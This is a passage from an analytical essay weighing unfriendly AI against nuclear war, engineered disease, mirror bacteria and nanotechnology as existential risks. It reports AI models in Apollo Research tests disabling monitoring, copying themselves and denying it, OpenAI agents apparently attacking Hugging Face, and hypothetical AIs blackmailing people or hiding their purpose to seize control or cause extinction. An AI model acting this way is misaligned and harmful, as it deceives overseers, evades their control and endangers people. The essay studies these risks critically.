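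Yudkowsky answers that people should prepare for a sudden jump in AI anyway. The technical work would still be useful if AI grew slowly, whereas a plan that relies on slow growth fails completely if there is a jump. This is a good reason for AI researchers to be careful. It is less useful for deciding whether AI is a bigger danger than nanotechnological war, because that depends on how likely each scenario is as well as how bad it would be.

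### Sooner or later, and with few people at work

Humanity may never fight a nuclear war or build a nanofactory, but Yudkowsky finds it implausible that people could survive for millions of years without anyone building a mind more intelligent than a human. He compares this to dealing from a pack of cards, where the ace of clubs will eventually turn up if you keep dealing. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes a similar claim Bostrom made in 2002, that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point "no matter what".

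A small annual risk can become a large one over time. If the chance of somebody building an unfriendly AI were 1% a year, and each year were independent of the others, it would reach 63% over a century. The same calculation applies to nuclear war, so Yudkowsky's argument also needs the claim that a friendly AI might end this recurring risk by preventing anyone from building an unfriendly one. He also expects friendly AI to help with nanotechnology, but doesn't see how nanotechnology would make friendly AI easier to build.

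Even if people must face the problem eventually, they need not work on it now. In the interview Yudkowsky said that his behaviour implied a median date of about 2030 for AI, and that he would be shocked if it took another century, unless civilisation collapsed first. He thought his uncertainty about the date did not affect his decision, but it would have to if the date were far enough away. If AI were 200 years off and a nanotechnological war were likely within 50, preventing the war would have to come first, since otherwise there might be nobody left to build the AI.

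The claim about neglect was the easiest to check. Yudkowsky searched the technical literature and found mainly short, unconnected papers whose only major shared reference was Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The leading AI textbook discussed the danger and called for research, but in 2006 he considered it an exception. He thought years of broken promises had made researchers afraid to talk about human-level AI. He also suggested that discussing human-level AI already felt daring, so few people went on to ask what would happen if an AI became far more intelligent than humans, or how to make it friendly.

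Baez asked whether someone worried about the environment should work on shorter-term problems first. Yudkowsky replied that friendly AI had "the single largest absolute scope" of any existential risk he knew of. He also thought that an additional person could do the most good there, because practically nobody was working on it, and that his own abilities seemed to suit it.

Yudkowsky warned Baez not to trust his feelings about scale. In one experiment, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Yudkowsky argued that saving 95% of the world's species rather than 80% mattered far less than whether intelligent life survived at all. His ranking also depended partly on how many people already worked on each problem. He said that millions worked on the environment, and that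 if millions were instead working on friendly AI and perhaps ten on the environment, he could imagine giving the next dollar to the environment.

### The challenge on Less Wrong

In April 2012 a member of Less Wrong asked why the forum and the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found, worried so much more about AI than about anything else. The post, *against "AI risk"*, listed other risks, including biological and nanotechnological disasters, highly destructive war and the spread of bad philosophies. It also listed two risks from *uploads*, which are human minds copied into computers. Uploads might multiply until they were all desperately poor, or one of them might take over the world and stop it from improving. The member thought that focusing on one way the world could end made the group look like a doomsday cult.

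The most detailed answer probably came from Carl Shulman, since a later reply attributes its argument to him. Shulman was not a neutral judge, as he had been a visiting fellow at the institute and co-wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with Yudkowsky, Salamon and others. But he said he had put significant effort into researching nuclear winter, biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate risks and robotic weapons, and had found no area as large and as neglected as AI.

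He thought a biological catastrophe was much more likely than human extinction from one, while for AI the two chances were close. Far more money also went into biological risks than into AI risks, partly because governments and donors care about catastrophes that people would survive. Someone who cared especially about extinction could therefore expect others to spend more on disease than she would, and could leave it to them.

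Shulman then asked how nanotechnology could cause human extinction after a war that neither side won. Replicators might spread through the wild and destroy the habitat that primitive humans would need, or huge numbers of robotic weapons might hunt down the survivors. He had read decades of work by the Foresight Institute and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and was "not very impressed" by the size of the risk or by the opportunities to reduce it. He acknowledged that others disagreed, and that experts in a survey had given nanotechnology considerable weight. Yudkowsky often named nanotechnology as the risk he would work on if he knew that AI was impossible.

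Shulman's answer fills a gap in Gubrud's case, because Gubrud mostly explained why a nanotechnological war would start and said less about why it would kill everyone. But Shulman gave only his conclusions, so readers could not check how he had weighed the evidence. He also assumed that a damaged civilisation would probably recover. He said survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities and replace some fossil fuel with water power and biomass. Another member replied that rivers can supply power only in some places, that biomass is a poor fuel for trains and aircraft, and that most people know little about technology outside their own work. If recovery is doubtful, wars and plagues become more serious existential risks, and unfriendly AI outranks them by less.

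The lead also depends on what counts as AI. Shulman included uploads, so he treated several of the suggested alternatives as forms of AI risk. Wei Dai, who wrote *against "AI risk"*, objected that Yudkowsky had distinguished uploads from AI in his writing, and that most people hearing "AI risk" would think of a machine that rapidly destroys civilisation. Shulman agreed that outsiders would understand the term that way. His comparison supports ranking advanced artificial minds of every kind first, which is a broader claim than ranking a sudden takeover first.

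Another commenter questioned whether anybody could do useful work so early. The commenter said that Bill Gates would take up AI risk once it was clear what to do about it, and doubted that people with little expertise could have prevented a physics disaster ten years in advance. Neither Yudkowsky's premises nor Shulman's answer fully addresses this objection, since an enormous problem can be neglected because nobody yet knows how to make progress on it.

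### Nanotechnology as the AI's tool

Nanotechnology remained part of Yudkowsky's account after he stopped treating it as the main danger. An AI that exists only on computers needs some way to act on the physical world, and he thought molecular manufacturing would be an attractive one because of its speed.

Yudkowsky imagined how an AI might get nanotechnology. The AI first learns to design proteins that do particular jobs. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order (some promised delivery within 72 hours). It bribes, blackmails or tricks somebody into mixing the vials that the laboratories send. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. He guessed that this might take a week, which an AI thinking a million times faster than a person would experience as more than 19,000 years.

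An AI that thought quickly would still face some delays. Its factories would need as much energy and produce as much heat as anyone else's. A build-up that doubled every fifteen minutes would need more energy than the world supplies before it reached a million tonnes. An AI might find a more efficient process, or need far fewer machines to defeat humanity than a country would need to defeat a rival. But Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that events would happen on the AI's timescale once it has nanotechnology, because some would be limited by how fast its machines could gather energy and get rid of heat.

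In 2010 a critic on Less Wrong asked how much of the threat from AI would remain if advanced nanotechnology were impossible. An AI could still attack computer networks and take over infrastructure, but human hackers could do some of that too, and a large solar storm might cause comparable damage. So it might be just as useful to strengthen the infrastructure. The critic suspected that people overestimated intelligence and were treating nanotechnology as certain.

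A defender answered that judging an AI's danger by a list of weapons is a mistake. Engineers do not make software secure by fixing only the faults they have noticed. If Drexler had died before he thought of molecular manufacturing, people might have left it off the list and wrongly concluded that AI was safe. A chimpanzee that listed every way it could imagine humans attacking would make the same mistake.

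The critic replied that a believer could use this reasoning to dismiss any evidence. Whenever someone ruled out a method, the believer could say that the AI would think of another. The defender conceded that if nobody could find a case where greater intelligence would help, that would count against the danger. But he thought that biological attacks, computer attacks and nanotechnological war were all contests of invention, where intelligence gives a decisive advantage. He added that the armies of 2000 could easily defeat those of 1800, even though the people were no more intelligent.

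Yudkowsky had used chess to make a similar argument. A weak player can predict that a strong player will win without being able to predict the moves. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares still hold that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, even though nobody can say exactly how. But chess players begin with equal pieces, and even a beginner can beat a grandmaster who has only a king. An AI would start with few machines of its own, so the outcome depends on how much its intelligence could make up for that.

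Without nanotechnology, the AI would probably need people for longer, to run the power stations and make the computer chips until robots could do it, which might take years. The AI could make itself indispensable in that time, but people could also notice what was happening. The critic's objection therefore weakens the claim that there would be no second attempt more than the claim that a superintelligence would be a dangerous opponent. As Gubrud noticed, ordinary machinery could also build more machinery if AI replaced the workers, so a slower takeover might still end in human extinction.

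### What Baez decided

Baez called Yudkowsky's argument "ably argued" but did not take up friendly AI. Some readers assumed the conversation had made no difference to him, and he corrected them in *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, another Less Wrong discussion. He had already decided in 2010 to give up his research in pure mathematics and quantum gravity, and was interviewing people to help him choose what to do next. Yudkowsky had helped persuade him not to take up environmentalism "in the customary sense". Baez wanted to do something new that used his 40 years of mathematical experience.

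He gave his fuller answer in April 2011, which *What To Do* reproduces in part. He had started the Azimuth Project, an online collaboration on environmental problems, and was developing mathematics there for understanding complex networks. He thought the project might fail but was at least unconventional, and he admitted he was not satisfied with his answer. He had accepted Yudkowsky's advice about crowded fields and comparative advantage, but not his conclusion about AI.

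More generally, Baez said he might prefer a high chance of doing a small amount of good to a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount, and that neither choice had to be irrational. Suppose one project has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives, and another is certain to save 100. The first saves 1,000 lives on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody.

A reader answered with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the average value of some quantity. Baez replied that the theorem assumes a person can list and rank the options, and that people changing careers can do neither. The reader asked how Baez could justify choosing one option over another if he could not say which was better. But the theorem does not require the quantity to be the number of lives saved, so it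 cannot by itself show that Baez should have chosen AI.

Egan made a harsher version of this objection, and Baez seems to have agreed with him that multiplying huge stakes by tiny probabilities is an unstable way to decide. Yudkowsky denied that the probabilities were tiny, and put the chance of badly made AI wiping out humanity at easily more than 10%. One reader asked for calculations to support even 1%. Another estimated the chance by dividing the route to disaster into steps and making his own high guesses for each, and arrived at about 12% or more if civilisation lasted long enough.

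Baez's objection partly stands even if the danger is 10%, because he had to consider the chance that his own work would prevent the disaster. If one more mathematician would remove a millionth of a 10% risk, his chance of preventing it would be one in ten million. Someone who cares only about average results will still find the work worthwhile, but someone who shares Baez's preference for likely success may not.

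He made this choice even though, according to Open Philanthropy's *Notes from conversation with John Baez*, he thought people underestimated nanotechnology's potential because it seemed too far-fetched. He doubted grey goo because he thought artificial replicators would struggle to compete with microbes that natural selection had refined.

### What has changed since Yudkowsky made the case

AI systems have begun to help improve AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and revise programs and keeps the ones that score best on automatic tests. It found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

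This makes an intelligence explosion more plausible than it was when Yudkowsky had only an analogy with a nuclear reactor. But the saving was only 1%, and people chose the task and applied the result, so this is weak evidence that improvements would ever multiply fast enough for one AI to overpower the rest.

The premise that AI would work against countermeasures has also become less speculative. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. The researchers gave language models a goal and put them in invented situations where they would discover that their developers planned to monitor or replace them. Some models tried to switch off the monitoring or copy what they took to be themselves to another computer, and some denied it when asked. This behaviour fits Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would resist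 changes that threatened its goals, although in many of these tests the researchers had told the models to pursue the goal at all costs.

People did get a second attempt. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. The incident shows that AI's dangers can come with warning, contrary to Yudkowsky's fear. But OpenAI needed a week to trace the attack to its own systems, and a more capable AI might do much more in that time. Recovery from this failure is also little evidence that people could recover from one caused by a superintelligence.

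Of the argument's premises, neglect has weakened most. In 2011 Yudkowsky could say that practically nobody was working on friendly AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, including a commitment to test the security of their systems before release. Much of this attention goes to security and regulation, and an additional researcher might still do a great deal of good by studying how to give a superintelligence the right goals. But that is now a claim about particular kinds of work, and nobody can still support it by pointing out that the field is almost empty.

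## The case for nuclear war and engineered disease

Someone can accept that nanofactories and superintelligence would be dangerous and still give priority to dangers that already exist. Michael Vermeer is a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he called pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns", more so than AI doom.

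Nine countries own more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and could use them today without any scientific breakthrough. Governments have also come close to using them by mistake. In November 1979, American officers saw signs of a massive Soviet attack on their screens because a training exercise had got into the live warning system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. These incidents are ambiguous evidence, since somebody caught the error each time. But they show how a nuclear war could start without anyone wanting one, whereas Gubrud had to imagine how a nanotechnological war might start.

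A natural strain of influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak ended there, but a contagious germ might have gone much further.

There are also known ways to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons and disease, whereas a Less Wrong commenter doubted that anybody could yet do useful work against unfriendly AI. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, which has brought the world total far below its peak in the mid-1980s. Health workers eradicated smallpox by vaccinating people.

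Even when a remedy is known, a newcomer may not be useful, because governments may refuse to apply it or plenty of people may already be working on it. These dangers are well known. The US Congress passed a law on managing global catastrophic risks in 2022, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed them at RAND.

### From burning cities to famine

In the worst forecasts of nuclear war, most of the victims die of hunger, far from any explosion. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes how this could happen. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. If there is enough fuel and the weather is right, the fires merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air can carry soot into the stratosphere. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot in the stratosphere is above the rain and can stay there for years. It blocks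 sunlight, which cools the land and reduces rainfall, and crops fail. Scientists in the 1980s called this a nuclear winter.

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war. Five of their scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan. The sixth is a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, in which China is also attacked.

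| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Size of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

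A 15-kiloton weapon is about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Even the smallest of these wars would cut calories from the world's main crops by an average of 7% for five years, the largest drop since records began in 1961. In the largest war, farmland would cool by up to 15°C, and harvests would be down by about 90% three or four years after the war. Fish catches would fall less, but fish provide too few calories to make up the difference.

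The death tolls depend heavily on what people and governments do. Xia's team assumed that countries would stop trading food, that stored food would run out in the first year, and that people would eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. They did not allow for greenhouses, hardier crops or foods that need little light, all of which could save lives. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse. In the scenario with 47 million tonnes of soot, they projected 2.5 billion deaths, but there would be enough food for everyone if people shared it equally across the world, wasted none at home and ate all the crops now fed to animals.

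Later work on the food system has not settled which outcome is more likely. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an online review, concludes that doing nothing would lead to widespread famine and that a rapid, large-scale response could prevent it. But even a smaller nuclear war would severely disrupt trade, and nobody has calibrated the crop models for light as dim as in a nuclear winter.

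Soot and gases from the explosions would also harm people far from the war by damaging the ozone layer, which would let more ultraviolet light through. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) used earlier simulations of wars producing 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. It found that the risk of sunburn would rise significantly in the worst years, particularly for people with lighter skin. This harm would be minor compared with the loss of most of the world's harvest.

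### The dispute over soot

Scientists mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world, but they disagree about how much would get there. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, published *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They modelled Xia's smallest war, in which India and Pakistan explode 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons each, but also simulated the fireballs and the spread of the fires. Their results imply that only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere, roughly a twenty-fifth of the amount Xia used. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) contrasts their finding of no nuclear winter with a 2014 study by Mills and colleagues, which predicted one.

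The difference depends mainly on whether cities would burn in firestorms. Hiroshima did in 1945, but Nagasaki did not. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *a non alarmist model of nuclear winter* summarises the positions. The Los Alamos team found firestorms highly unlikely even where there was a lot to burn, but considered only the smaller type of weapon. A team at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, did not estimate how likely firestorms were but found, like the Rutgers group, that a firestorm would lift a much larger share of its soot into the stratosphere than an ordinary fire would.

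Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 absorbed sunlight, rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for months, as the climate models predict. But those fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot there, 250 times less than Xia's smallest war scenario, and they do not show how a modern city of concrete and steel would burn. Better maps of combustible material might help. *COMBUST* (2025) estimates how much there is in built-up areas of the United States.

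Employers may also have influenced the debate. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) observed that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. He suggested that the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a surprise attack makes little sense if its soot would starve the attacker too. He accepted, however, that much of the uncertainty is real and that neither group has been politically neutral.

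Congress asked the National Academies to review the evidence, and their committee did not take a side. It did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. Its members thought the greatest uncertainties were in how cities burn and how people respond to the damage. They proposed that researchers study wars with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single explosion, and noted that countries would probably use about half of their arsenals. Xia's largest war puts 4,400 weapons on cities alone, more than twice as many as the committee's largest scenario uses on all targets, so her figure of more than five billion deaths is best read as an estimate for an extreme war. At the report's launch, the Academies asked researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. A United Nations panel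 expects to publish its own study in 2027.

The dispute matters a great deal for the ranking. If the Los Alamos team is right, and its result also holds for larger weapons, a nuclear war could still kill hundreds of millions of people but would not threaten nearly everyone else with starvation.

### Arms control after New START

Arms control, the most familiar remedy for nuclear war, has lately been failing. New START, a treaty signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree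 quick arms talks needed* (2026).

President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. China has increased its arsenal from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. It has resisted joining, and Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) linked this reluctance to its arsenal still being much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

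The treaty also gave each side information about the other. Woolf (2026) argued in *Four options for arms control after New START* that monitoring had helped both governments avoid misunderstandings and worst-case assumptions. Treder feared that nanofactories would leave governments guessing about each other's weapons, and the end of New START has made that problem worse for existing weapons.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated the declaration by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". But they set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In a possible sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States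 and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

Daryl Kimball was unimpressed in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), noting that these three countries, Britain and France have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. By December there were still no negotiations on a new treaty. Kimball's organisation campaigns for arms control, but his account of the failure is hard to dispute. The lapse makes nuclear war a more urgent problem, but not necessarily one that a newcomer can more easily help with, since so much depends on those three countries' leaders.

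### What limits terrorists and states

Starting a nuclear war would normally take a government, but a small group might be able to start an epidemic. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, asked whether terrorists could destroy humanity by disease or any other means. They thought it theoretically possible but extremely unlikely in the near to medium term.

Few groups would want to wipe out humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman found the most plausible motives in apocalyptic religion, extreme environmentalism, and the view that ending all life would be justified because it would end all suffering. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to bring about an apocalyptic war and tried to obtain biological and nuclear weapons. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Some groups want their own members to survive. An environmental group called RISE planned to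 kill everyone else and repopulate the Earth, so it had no use for a weapon that would make the planet uninhabitable.

Among eight billion people, a few almost certainly would like to kill everyone. But one person can do much less than a group, and a group has to find several capable people who share that goal. Each new recruit might also change their mind and go to the police.

Terrorists would face technical barriers too. Of the existing weapons that terrorists might plausibly make and release on their own, Kallenborn and Ackerman thought only germs could directly threaten humanity's survival, because germs multiply and spread by themselves. But the deadliest diseases usually aren't the most contagious, and people try to contain epidemics. Kallenborn and Ackerman thought traditional methods were unlikely to produce a germ that could overcome these obstacles.

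Modern biotechnology might eventually do so, and it is getting easier to use. Student teams now enter competitions with projects that only experienced laboratory staff could have managed a few years earlier. Experts disagree about how far this will go. Some stress how little anyone understands about how genes interact, while others think most of the obstacles will be overcome in time. The case for working to prevent engineered disease therefore depends more on where biotechnology is heading than on what terrorists can do today.

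Terrorists might also do harm indirectly, by sabotaging a mission to deflect an asteroid or some other attempt to prevent a catastrophe. This would need much less skill, but it could threaten humanity only if the attack came at exactly the wrong moment.

States have far more scientists and money than terrorists. Their main deterrent is that a contagious disease could spread back and kill their own people, which is one reason Gubrud thought such weapons useless in a war between equals. That risk gives governments a good reason not to use these weapons, but it has not always stopped governments from making them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Even a weapon its owners never intend to use can escape, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk.

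### Mirror life

The nearest living counterpart to grey goo is a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to respond to reversed ones. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. The bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the wild with little to stop them. The group, some of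 whom had previously hoped to make mirror cells, thought that making a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe.

Mirror bacteria are in some ways a more credible danger than grey goo. Ordinary bacteria already feed and copy themselves in the wild, whereas nobody has shown that a free-living nanomachine could. Baez doubted that artificial replicators could compete with natural microbes, but a mirror bacterium might have an advantage if nothing could eat it. Like the replicator McCluskey described, it could also kill far more than it converted into copies of itself.

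Mirror bacteria would have trouble finding food, however. Much of what bacteria eat comes from other living things and would have the wrong handedness for them. They would have to live on simpler nutrients that have no handedness, or on the few others they could use. They might therefore grow too slowly to do much harm, but nobody can safely test this by releasing them.

Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which mirror-life research to avoid. Much of the debate since the warning has been about how close research should come to creating a living mirror cell. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life is an encouraging example for anyone who wants to work on biological risks, because the scientists best placed to create the danger noticed it years in advance, and avoiding it may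 require little sacrifice.

### What AI adds

AI could give novices expert advice and so weaken the barriers that Kallenborn and Ackerman described. Researchers tested this in a randomised trial reported in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to carry out biological laboratory work and gave some of them access to AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

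These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. One more success in the AI group would have made the results almost identical, and a trial with so few successes could easily miss a real doubling of the success rate. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it is weak evidence about small effects and does not cover the more capable models released since.

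AI may help people who already have skills and money more than it helps beginners. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, so outside checks would be useful. If its judgement is right, states and well-funded groups are a more immediate worry than lone beginners.

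AI could also make nuclear war more likely. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke described six ways that using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems might escalate a conflict. They were less worried about swarms of autonomous weapons, which they thought would remain too expensive and too hard to produce in large enough numbers to rival existing weapons of mass destruction. Nanofactories would remove those limits, so this argument would not apply to the war that Gubrud imagined.

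### Who would survive

The main objection to putting these dangers first is that they would probably leave survivors. Even in the largest war Xia modeled, about a billion of the 6.7 billion people in her calculations would survive both the direct effects of the weapons and the famine. Australia would still grow enough wheat to feed its people, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, although both might face large numbers of refugees and shortages of imported goods.

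Isolation can also protect people from disease. When influenza reached the Pacific in 1918, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its population. Places other than bunkers can therefore serve as refuges, but somebody has to close them in time, which would be hard if people could carry a disease for weeks before falling ill.

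In 2025, Vermeer and two RAND colleagues examined more systematically whether an AI trying to kill everyone could succeed by using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

They concluded that the AI would probably fail with nuclear weapons even if it could fire every warhead in the world. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Even if the AI chose the targets that would burn best, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

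They thought disease was a more plausible route to extinction. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases might come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off.

The study's most surprising finding was that a few hundred million tonnes of powerful greenhouse gases could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. Industry can make these gases, which are much stronger than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The amount needed weighs less than the plastic the world makes in a year, but someone would have to produce it without being stopped. The team did not think carbon dioxide would make humans extinct, since people could move as far as the poles.

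The team concluded that to succeed by any of these routes, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after society had collapsed. The last condition matters for the ranking because armies usually stop fighting when they have won or can no longer fight, and a germ cannot look for people who are hiding, whereas an AI could keep hunting for them. The study weakens the claim that nuclear war would cause extinction on its own, but it helps explain why Yudkowsky thinks an AI is different.

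The study cannot rule out methods it did not cover, but its practical advice does not depend on who attacks. Vermeer recommended reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching for new epidemics and supporting research on AI safety.

### Whether survivors would recover

A catastrophe that leaves survivors can still be existential if they never rebuild. Their small numbers alone would probably not prevent them from rebuilding. If 800,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, they would reach eight billion in about 920 years. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the rate before modern medicine, it would take about 9,200 years. Both are short compared with the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed.

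But the survivors might be too scattered to help one another. If one person in 10,000 survived in every region, a city of a million would have 100 people left, and few of them would know how to run a power station or make antibiotics. A nuclear war that spared most of Australia would leave far more people in one place, with working schools, farms and hospitals. Two catastrophes with the same death toll could have very different long-term effects.

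The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in a few years, but European societies survived and later flourished. The peoples of the Americas fared much worse after 1492, when disease, war and conquest destroyed most of their population and their largest states. We can't learn much from either case about a collapse that affects every country at once. Bostrom feared that survivors might never rebuild without easily accessible fuel, while Shulman thought they probably could, but nobody has been able to test either view.

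Survivors could also face a second disaster before recovering from the first. If the National Academies committee is right that countries would use about half their arsenals, thousands of warheads would remain after a major war. Frightened governments might then rush to build new weapons or powerful AI and take less care over safety. A war might instead destroy the factories that make advanced computer chips and delay AI by decades, giving researchers more time to make it safe. It is unclear which effect would be greater.

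Modest differences in these judgements can change the ranking. Suppose, with invented figures, that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening this century and unfriendly AI has a 1% chance of destroying humanity. If one nuclear war in 50 would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, the existential risk from nuclear war is 0.2%, a fifth of the risk from AI. If the figure is one in five, the risk from nuclear war is 2%, twice that from AI.

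People who mainly want to protect those alive today have less need to know whether humanity would recover. To them, a war that kills five billion people is almost as bad as extinction, and in this example it would be ten times as likely.

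## Whether molecular manufacturing can be built, and how soon

Nuclear warheads and contagious germs exist, but nobody has built a nanofactory. If nobody ever can, nanotechnological war doesn't belong in the ranking, although, as Gubrud points out, AI could still run an arms race with ordinary factories. If engineers could build one but would need another century, most people who worry about it now could reasonably work on something else first.

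Besides atomic precision, the case for putting nanotechnological war first depends on a factory that is cheap, fast and able to copy itself in about a day. A laboratory that can only place a few atoms precisely is no threat to anybody.

### Drexler's case

In *Nanosystems* (1992), the technical book that followed *Engines of Creation*, Drexler tried to show that such a factory would break no known law of physics. He proposed building machines from stiff, diamond-like material and running them in a vacuum. In a process called *mechanosynthesis*, an arm would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the product, form a bond there, and pull back, leaving some atoms behind. Drexler argued that this would avoid most of the unwanted reactions that happen in a solution, because the arm would keep molecules apart until they were in position. He thought each arm could do about a million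 operations a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

He could not build any of this, so he relied on calculations from textbook physics, such as how far heat would shake the arm.

Drexler also argued that living cells already do something similar. A ribosome is a molecular machine that reads genetic instructions and joins amino acids to make a protein. In bacteria, it adds up to about 20 amino acids a second and gets roughly one in a few thousand wrong. Ribosomes prove that tiny machines can assemble molecules by following instructions. But they work in water, make only one class of molecule, and are about 50,000 times slower than the mechanical arms he proposed, so they are much weaker evidence that a diamond factory is possible.

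### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that a chemical reaction depends on the positions of all the atoms nearby. A machine would need many arms to control it, but they would not fit because they are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which atoms would cling to the arm carrying them. He considered both fundamental.

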